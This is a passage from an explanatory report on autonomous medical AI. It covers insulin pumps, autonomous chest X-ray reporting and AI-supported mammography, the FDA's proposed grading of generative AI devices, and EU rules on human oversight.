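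| Alarms | Tell the user about a hazard | The pump wakes the patient when blood sugar is low |
| Fallback mode | Takes over when the device detects a fault | The pump returns to a preset rate if the sensor disconnects |
| Data log | Records doses, faults and interventions | The maker can investigate what went wrong overnight |

Limits are especially valuable because they can work even when the algorithm is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports high blood sugar all night, the algorithm will keep directing the pump to deliver more insulin, but a limit on the total can stop the pump before the dose becomes dangerous. If the patient's blood sugar really is high, the same limit could leave them with too little insulin, so the pump also needs to warn them when it reaches the limit.

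The patient usually supervises the pump, or a parent does if the patient is a child. This is on-the-loop oversight without a clinician watching in real time. The patient can stop the pump or eat sugar, and may notice symptoms before a nurse monitoring remotely would. But a sleeping patient can't supervise the pump until an alarm wakes them. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers consider how long users take to react and what training they need to take over safely.

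Good automatic control can also hide a problem. If an infection makes a patient need more insulin, the pump may keep their blood sugar steady by raising the dose, so the usual warning sign, high blood sugar, never appears. The FDA recommends showing users how much treatment the device is giving as well as the measurement it controls. It also warns that people may lose the skill to make treatment decisions themselves, which matters if a pump fails and its owner hasn't calculated a dose for years.

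Saenz and colleagues argue that autonomous AI differs fundamentally from traditional insulin pumps, which follow relatively simple rules. The pumps' safety record is therefore weak evidence that a system using a complex model learned from data is safe. Their safety features are a better precedent, because a maximum dose limits both kinds of system equally. These features are harder to apply to diagnosis, because there is no equivalent of a maximum dose for a result wrongly reported as normal.

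### X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some normal chest X-rays by itself. It received a European certificate in 2022 as a device in the second-highest of four risk classes, and the imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

The program writes a report only if it is highly confident that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. A stricter confidence threshold reduces missed abnormalities but saves radiologists less work. An Oxipit executive says in Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* that the company started with a program that reports about 30% of cases on average, so that it would pick only those in which its confidence was extremely high.

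In a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays, 4,644 of them normal, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% for abnormal X-rays but a specificity of only 36.4%, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance*. It cleared about 1,700 normal X-rays and about 10 abnormal ones, and left the other 82% for radiologists. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of normal X-rays from radiologists' work, and the researchers found no major mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size could easily contain no major mistakes even if the program made one per 1,000 X-rays.

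Published error rates also need careful reading because they can use different denominators. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) evaluated software that cleared 20% of X-rays as normal. The software wrongly cleared 36 X-rays, or 0.77% of all those it assessed, but most of the X-rays it assessed still went to a radiologist. About 4% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal. Radiologists who audited the errors considered none of them clinically significant. That is more reassuring than the percentage, but it depends on the radiologists' judgment of what matters.

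Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes how the company introduces ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs the program on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many the program could report. The program then drafts reports under supervision, and later issues them by itself. According to DOTmed, the program spent a year in supervised use before certification and processed more than 500,000 X-rays. DOTmed also quotes the company's claim that there were no clinically relevant errors.

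Once the program works alone, a person regularly audits a sample of its reports, according to Hardian Health, whose clients include Oxipit. An audit could show that the program has started to miss more disease, but most of the affected patients' X-rays won't be in the sample.

Doctors' organizations are wary of this arrangement. The American Medical Association wants a physician who could do the same work without AI to be in the loop for medical decisions, "with few exceptions". ChestLink also poses a technical risk because it may not recognize every abnormality. It builds on an earlier Oxipit product that recognizes 75 findings. DOTmed reports that these make up about 90% of the abnormalities radiologists encounter. For the remaining 10%, safety depends on ChestLink treating an unfamiliar X-ray as uncertain instead of normal.

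Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* says "partial autonomy" is a more accurate description than "fully autonomous". IDx-DR is partly autonomous in the same sense, since a specialist should also see the patients it flags.

### One radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden's breast screening program. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, AI determined how many radiologists read each scan by giving it a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. That is close to the 45% expected if a tenth of scans score 10, which would lower the average from 2 readings per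 woman to 1.1.

The main worry was that one radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The screening may have missed these cancers, or they may have grown quickly afterward.

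HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cases in groups of about 53,000 women each. The difference of 11 cases could be due to chance, though news reports described it as a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than an agreed margin, and the results showed that it was not.

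Screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, without a higher rate of false positives, according to Lund University and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumors among the interval cancers, which suggests earlier detection may have helped some women.

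A more radical step would be for no radiologist to read low-risk scans. MASAI doesn't show whether this is safe, because a radiologist read every scan and could act on suspicious findings even when the AI gave the scan a score of 1. Suppose a screening program left 50,000 low-scoring scans unread, and a radiologist would have found cancer in 1 of every 5,000. Ten women would wrongly receive a normal result and might wait two years for their next scan. A trial of AI-only reading would need to count such cases and compare them with any benefit from the time radiologists saved.

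### How the exceptions compare

The devices have less in common than the word "autonomous" suggests:

| Device | Task | When an error becomes apparent | Cost of failing to act | Cost of acting wrongly | Can anyone reverse an error? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Detect one disease | Immediately to years later | Delayed treatment, possibly lost vision | An unnecessary eye exam | A later test can find the disease but not restore sight | Retest or refer |
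| Defibrillator | Shock or don't shock | Seconds to minutes | Usually death | Pain, occasionally a dangerous rhythm | No | Chest compressions and an ambulance |
| Insulin pump | Adjust one drug | Minutes to hours | High blood sugar | Dangerously low blood sugar | Partly, by eating sugar | Preset rate or injections |
| ChestLink | Rule out many abnormalities | Often months, unless an audit finds it | A radiologist reads the X-ray as usual | A missed disease, such as cancer | Yes, if someone notices in time | Radiologist |
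| AI in MASAI | Choose one reader or two | Up to two years | Extra reading time | A second reader isn't there to catch a cancer | Partly, at the next screening | At least one radiologist reads every scan |

ChestLink acts by reporting an X-ray as normal, and the AI in MASAI acts by assigning a single reader. Each device has a fairly narrow task and some kind of fallback. Someone can also compare its decisions with what happened to the patient, though this takes seconds for a defibrillator and years for a cancer screening program.

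### Do these features justify the exceptions?

A list of features drawn from permitted devices will always describe those devices. The list justifies permitting them only if the features also explain why the devices can work safely without review, and some features explain this better than others.

A narrow task makes a device easier to test. IDx-DR checks for one condition, so a trial with 198 affected patients could measure its sensitivity reasonably well. The same number of patients spread across 75 chest abnormalities would average fewer than three per abnormality. But a narrow device can still be dangerous, and there is a risk that nobody looks for anything else.

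Reversibility can't be a requirement, because nobody can take back a shock or a dose of insulin. Defibrillators and insulin pumps are justified because waiting for a clinician would be worse. This is obvious for a defibrillator. For an insulin pump, no clinician could approve a new dose every few minutes, so the patient would realistically have to make every adjustment alone, including at night.

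A fallback justifies autonomy only if it works when people need it. ChestLink's fallback is strong for the X-rays it passes to a radiologist, but it does not cover those the program wrongly clears. IDx-DR's fallback depends on patients returning for another test, and many may not.

The AI in MASAI shows that the features aren't sufficient either. It looks for one disease, researchers can check its results against later cancers, and radiologists are available as a fallback. Judged by these features, it is at least as good a candidate for working alone as ChestLink. But the features don't show how many cancers would go unnoticed if radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans.

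Permission also depends on what manufacturers ask for. Hardian Health urges manufacturers to claim more boldly that clinicians can rely on their products directly, though it acknowledges that this requires more evidence. Some software may need a clinician's review only because its manufacturer never sought approval to work without one, so the list of permitted devices is a poor guide to which tasks are safe to automate.

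A better test is whether patients fare better without review than with the review they would realistically get. Eye screening without review passes most easily in a clinic whose patients rarely see an eye specialist, and less easily in a hospital where a specialist could examine everyone that afternoon.

For ChestLink, the comparison is harder because the people who bear the risk aren't always those who benefit. A patient whose X-ray the program clears may get a faster result, but loses the chance that a radiologist would notice something. Much of the benefit goes to other patients, if radiologists use the time saved to read their scans sooner or more carefully. The ChestLink studies compared the program with radiologists' readings and did not measure whether other patients benefited. Of these devices, the one tested in MASAI has the best evidence about patients' health, because the trial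 followed women for two years and counted their cancers, but that device never worked without a radiologist.

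## How might the FDA grade the autonomy of generative AI devices?

The FDA is considering whether to grade generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces new text, images or other content. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, outlines the idea and lists 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

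Most devices the FDA has authorized so far take a limited kind of input and give a limited range of results. IDx-DR takes photographs of the eyes and returns one of two results, so researchers can test it by counting how often each result is right. A patient can ask a chatbot almost anything, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the device can also change after release, when its maker or the supplier of the underlying model updates it.

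### The two axes

The first axis describes what a software function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions, which the insulin program from earlier can illustrate:

| Position | What the insulin program might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the patient that their blood sugar was high on five mornings |
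| Action-directing information | Tell the patient to inject 22 units instead of 20 |
| Action under a health professional's supervision | Change the dose on the patient's pump while a clinician supervises |
| Fully autonomous action | Change the dose on the pump with no clinician supervising |

The FDA's example of non-directive information is a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. Taking action includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting an order set (a bundle of orders for tests and treatment). The label "supervised" could cover both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, although these are very different safeguards.

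The second axis describes how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples, which fit on a simplified grid:

| What the function does | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
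| Takes action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts an order set for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The two actions in the bottom row differ in risk even under the same supervision. With strep throat, a test has already confirmed the infection, and a poor choice of antibiotic usually causes a side effect or a slower recovery. A clot-dissolving drug given in error can be fatal. Advice about chest pain might also be riskier than an automatic strep prescription, even though the advice is only information.

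Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices that accounts for the probability and severity of harm. The grid's consequences axis corresponds to severity, and independence corresponds to probability because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight.

This comparison assumes that supervisors catch errors, but a supervisor who usually defers to an AI catches few of its misses, as the earlier calculation showed. A "supervised" device with such a supervisor would be closer to autonomous than its grade suggested. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA might sometimes evaluate the human and the AI as a team. Doing so before assigning a grade could show whether the supervisor catches the AI's errors.

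### Why "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the grade

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Hall Render reports that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer "may not" make such an output less directive, while Innolitics says that it does not.

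Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "People with readings like yours usually do better on 22 units than on 20. Talk to your doctor." The patient has insulin in the fridge and no appointment for six weeks. Being told to talk to a doctor doesn't help them judge whether 22 units is right, and they can inject it tonight. If the app instead showed the suggestion to the patient only after a doctor approved it, the doctor could catch a wrong dose before the patient saw it.

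Conversations make grading harder because they can change direction. A patient might begin by asking how insulin works, then mention their morning readings, and end up with a dose recommendation. Innolitics says the FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations instead of single replies.

The same output may also carry more risk for some users than for others. Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. The FDA is also considering placing functions that measure something or process a signal higher on the consequences axis, because users often can't check the result themselves.

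A more cautious device isn't always safer. If 1,000 people describe chest pain to a chatbot and 30 are having heart attacks, sending everyone to the emergency department catches all 30 but also sends 970 people who aren't. The FDA counts the delayed treatment that results from failing to send someone who needs help as a harm, but it also counts the unnecessary care, anxiety and lost trust that result from over-escalation.

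### What the grid leaves open

The grid doesn't determine whether software is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also finds no explanation of how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The criteria for excluding clinical decision support from the definition of a device remain the same, although they and the grid use similar ideas about whether a professional can check an output.

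The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Without them, two companies could grade similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for choosing between the grades. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, also fears abrupt jumps in regulatory requirements. If giving slightly more specific answers moved a product into a category that required a much larger study, the company might make the answers vaguer but no safer.

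The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but opposes treating patient-facing software as riskier just because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the decision is. A program that prepares questions for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a drug now. This is a reasonable way to grade individual products, as long as the review happens.

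### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Doctors take exams on a sample of medical knowledge, practice under supervision, and face further assessment during their careers. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative AI devices, starting with benchmarking, in which the maker runs the device through a large set of standard tests. These tests would cover the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, because a good underlying model can still perform badly in a poorly designed device.

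Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover, in four groups:

| Group | Examples of what the tests might check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Does the device recognize an emergency in time, stay within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and admit uncertainty? |
| Clinical proficiency | Does it know about drug interactions, ask useful follow-up questions, and adjust doses for weight and kidney function? |
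| Generalizability | Does it give consistent answers to a reworded question, and work equally well for people with different accents and reading levels? |
| Agentic skills, for devices that carry out multistep tasks | Does it notice when a tool fails, and stop for a human before an irreversible action? |

A device can also fail by refusing too many reasonable requests. The experts who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and so should any language model used as a grader. A model may have seen the questions from public tests in training. WSGR notes that the FDA asks whether outside organizations could keep hidden test sets.

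The second stage is clinical confirmation, which checks the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, researchers run the device on information from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, also called a silent deployment, the device runs in a working clinic without influencing care.
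3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes after randomly assigning them to care with or without the device.

Not every device would need a prospective study, but if a device's safety depends on supervision, its maker would need to test the supervisor as well as the device. The first two methods can't measure oversight because nobody acts on the outputs. A shadow deployment might show that the device proposed 32 units of insulin instead of 22, but not whether a nurse would have noticed.

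Researchers also need a benchmark for the device, and the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. According to WSGR, the agency also asks whether the benchmark should sometimes be the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait or no treatment at all. That benchmark would favor devices in places with few doctors, just as it favors autonomous eye screening there.

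The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that a device has general, humanlike ability. It would rather test the tasks in the device's intended use and report where the device is unreliable. The tests in the table could largely do this, so the disagreement is partly about wording, though the wording matters if a high overall score persuades a busy doctor to trust the device on a task it does badly. Lenz sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for familiar kinds of device testing, and thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how makers should specify what a device with such varied outputs is supposed to do.

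The comparison with doctors also fails when the software changes. A doctor's knowledge changes little in the month after an exam, but a supplier can replace a device's underlying model overnight. The FDA suggests repeating the original tests after a change. It also proposes letting model developers file confidential information about their models with the agency, including known weaknesses and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to this file with the developer's permission, but would still have to show that its own device was safe. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

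### Could monitoring make up for less evidence?

The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's risks and benefits if the maker monitored the device more closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and look for drift.

Innolitics strongly favors this. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version of the device on one group of patients and costs so much that it can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get such devices authorized and had already suggested the trade to the FDA in 2024, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

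However, monitoring detects some harms only after they have happened. Suppose a device seriously harms 1 in every 200 patients. It would have about a 22% chance of completing a 300-patient study without seriously harming anyone, but practically no chance of doing so in a study of 3,000. If the FDA accepted the smaller study and 10,000 patients used the device before monitoring revealed the problem, it would seriously harm about 50 of them. Limiting the first release to 1,000 patients would reduce that to about 5, provided the maker found the problem before expanding the release.

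The trade is therefore easier to justify for poison ivy than for stroke. It might also be harder to obtain than the paper suggests. According to Lenz, existing guidance allows data collected after release to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but the FDA has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers.

### UpDoc talks to patients, but a protocol sets the dose

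On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin (FDA, 2025). The agency cleared it as a drug dose calculator after finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, the insulin program mentioned earlier. In June 2026, UpDoc's maker called it the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods.

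A patient can tell the app about their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or chat. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from the company's patents that a language model manages this conversation and turns it into structured data, while a separate clinical algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's documents support the inference about the separate algorithm. They describe a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", and state that UpDoc bases its instructions solely on a protocol that the clinician defines.

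The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20%, so a patient on 20 units could go up to 24 at most in one step. The app can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

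The clinician can see the patient's readings, symptoms and doses, but doesn't approve each new dose. The patient decides whether to inject it. UpDoc would probably count as action-directing on the FDA's first axis and as having serious consequences on the second, since the agency gives adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of high-risk information.

A fixed protocol keeps a language model from inventing a dose, but it can't correct a wrong input. If the app recorded a blood sugar of 119 as 190, the protocol might raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The 20% limit would make such a mistake less dangerous. UpDoc's maker tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing, so the clearance is weak evidence about how often conversations with real patients produce wrong data.

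The FDA also approved some future changes in advance, such as new languages and new ways of entering data. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any such change to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same data must always produce the same dose.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson who wrote, after the discussion paper came out, that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. This seems to contradict UpDoc's announcement, but the two statements are most likely describing different things. UpDoc's maker says the cleared device contains a language model. But neither FDA document on the clearance mentions language models or generative AI, and the output that the FDA cleared, an insulin dose, comes from fixed rules.

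The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention UpDoc, so we can't be sure that this is why the FDA leaves it out. The documents also don't show whether FDA reviewers examined the language model. UpDoc is therefore a precedent for letting a cleared device converse with patients, but it gives little evidence of whether the FDA would let a generative model choose their treatment.

MedTech Dive also reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" designation to several generative tools, including ones that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. The designation does not authorize a company to sell the tool.

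### A way to reach patients before authorization

Some generative devices can reach patients without FDA authorization through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, the FDA announced the pilot on December 5, 2025, to let companies supply digital health devices under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. The payment model is unrelated to the eye screening trial of the same name.

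TEMPO participants collect data on how their devices perform while the FDA refrains from enforcing the authorization requirement. According to Medical Device Network, the agency wants to learn when such enforcement discretion is appropriate. The FDA is therefore already testing, on a limited scale, earlier access in exchange for later evidence, an approach that appears in the discussion paper only as a question.

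One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior, through phone calls with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports. Because conversation can be part of the treatment, a fixed protocol can't separate talking from treating as neatly as it does in UpDoc. A patient might also become suicidal during a call, when a missed warning could be fatal. How Limbic responds in such cases and how quickly a human can take over matter more than its average results.

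### What people told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the groups' argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is consistent with the American Medical Association's existing policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses. The position also serves providers' own interests, but their argument is strong when a supplier changes a model without telling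 the clinic, because a doctor who can question a strange answer still can't rerun thousands of tests after every update.

The Chamber also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules, and asks the FDA to develop its tests with industry and standards organizations. It suggests shadow deployments could sometimes supply reliable evidence for FDA review, and asks for examples.

Some patient advocates are more worried about products that the grid may never cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Otherwise, a company could avoid the FDA's tests by calling its product a general assistant, even if many people ask it about their insulin.

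The FDA has shown no clear sign of further action on the paper since comments closed on October 19. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After publishing a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to issue its main guidance, but it began approving plans for future software changes as early as 2020. Companies may similarly learn what the FDA will accept in generative devices from individual clearances and the TEMPO pilot.

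## What do Europe, the United Kingdom and China require?

European Union law will require makers of most medical AI to let people oversee it effectively, but it won't require a clinician to approve every output. China's rules for online care are stricter about prescriptions, which AI may not generate. The United Kingdom has not yet decided how to update its medical device rules, which predate most clinical AI.

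### Rule 11 and the harm a decision could cause

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, which the European Commission describes as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Makers can certify most class I software themselves. For the higher classes, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated.

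Rule 11 of the regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on what those decisions could do to the patient. The examples here come from guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU countries' device authorities:

| What the decisions could cause | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III | Analyzes scans to guide treatment of an acute stroke |
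| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb | Diagnoses depression from a patient's symptoms |
| Anything less serious | IIa | Ranks chemotherapy options for a health professional |

Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

A doctor's review doesn't lower the software's class. The US exclusion for advice that a professional can check has no European counterpart, so a program that falls outside device law in the US might still need certification by a notified body in the EU. Rule 11 also doesn't mention how likely the harm is. Read literally, it would put much software in class III, since errors such as a poor choice of chemotherapy can kill. In practice, classification is less strict. ChestLink, which reports some X-rays without a radiologist, has a class IIb certificate,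 although a missed lung cancer can be fatal.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 16, 2025) would change this system. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. According to RAPS, the Commission wants to avoid putting software with little effect on patients in high classes, and to follow IMDRF's grid of software roles and patient conditions.

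That grid is hard to turn into legal wording. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Suppose a program tells a doctor that a patient's morning blood sugar has been high for two weeks, and that such patients often need more insulin. One maker might say this only informs the doctor, while another might say it drives the next treatment decision. If a program's class depended on that distinction, similar programs could face very different checks.

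The existing Rule 11 applies for now. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must also agree on a final text.

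### Medical devices stay under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps medical devices under the AI Act and delays their high-risk duties by a year, to August 2, 2028. The Official Journal published it on July 24, 2026. Industry groups had wanted medical AI to be regulated under device law alone. Parliament proposed something similar for all regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final law made this change only for machinery.

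| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace some AI Act duties |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include emergency patient triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

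Many hospitals will keep using software that doesn't meet these requirements. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of an X-ray program in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That condition gives makers a reason to put off improvements. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

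The Commission may limit certain duties, including human oversight, where device law protects people at least as well. This power doesn't cover Article 26, which sets out the duties of hospitals and other users.

The revision of device law could still take medical AI out of most of the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a similar amendment to the Omnibus, arguing that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the obligations that make the label meaningful. The replacement safeguards would depend on later acts and standards, and nothing guarantees when they would arrive or what they would cover.

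A new Rule 11 could have a similar effect on some products even if medical devices stayed under the Act. Software that moved down to class I would usually no longer need a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk and its maker would have no duty under Article 14 to provide for human oversight.

### What Article 14 asks of the software

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this job must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

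| What the overseer must be able to do | How it might work for software that reads chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The maker discloses that it is less accurate on X-rays taken at the bedside, and a dashboard shows a sudden fall in flagged cases |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes real cases that the software got wrong |
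| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A radiologist can correct a report that the software issued as normal |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Staff press a button, and every X-ray goes to a radiologist |

The item on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy without protecting anyone. It requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and a maker might consider a warning in the manual enough. But flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a maker would have a stronger case if it had planted errors in a test and counted how many the reviewers caught.

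The power to override does little for a patient whose X-ray nobody looks at again. Stopping the system takes planning. An X-ray program is safe to switch off if there are enough radiologists to take over, but an insulin pump that simply stopped could leave its user without insulin overnight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. EU lawmakers chose not to require a person to approve each medical output, though the same article sets a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

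On-the-loop oversight can therefore comply with Article 14, but it won't always be enough. For a system that starts clot-dissolving drugs, a person watching a dashboard would probably notice a mistake too late, so approval before each dose might be the only proportionate measure.

### What hospitals must do

Under Article 26, an organization that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system's performance, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

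These requirements resemble the conditions for effective review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed, except that Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could presumably include it. A hospital that allowed 15 seconds for a three-minute check would find it hard to argue that it had supported its reviewers.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for some errors. A cancer that the software misses in January may not cause symptoms until the following year. By then the hospital may have deleted the log of what the software did, so it would be wise to keep logs for longer.

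Article 26 also requires organizations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the stand-alone systems on the Act's list, which doesn't include most medical devices. Hospitals must already support their staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When a score is already a decision

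Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which require either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and, in either case, safeguards for the patient.

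An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan.

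The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

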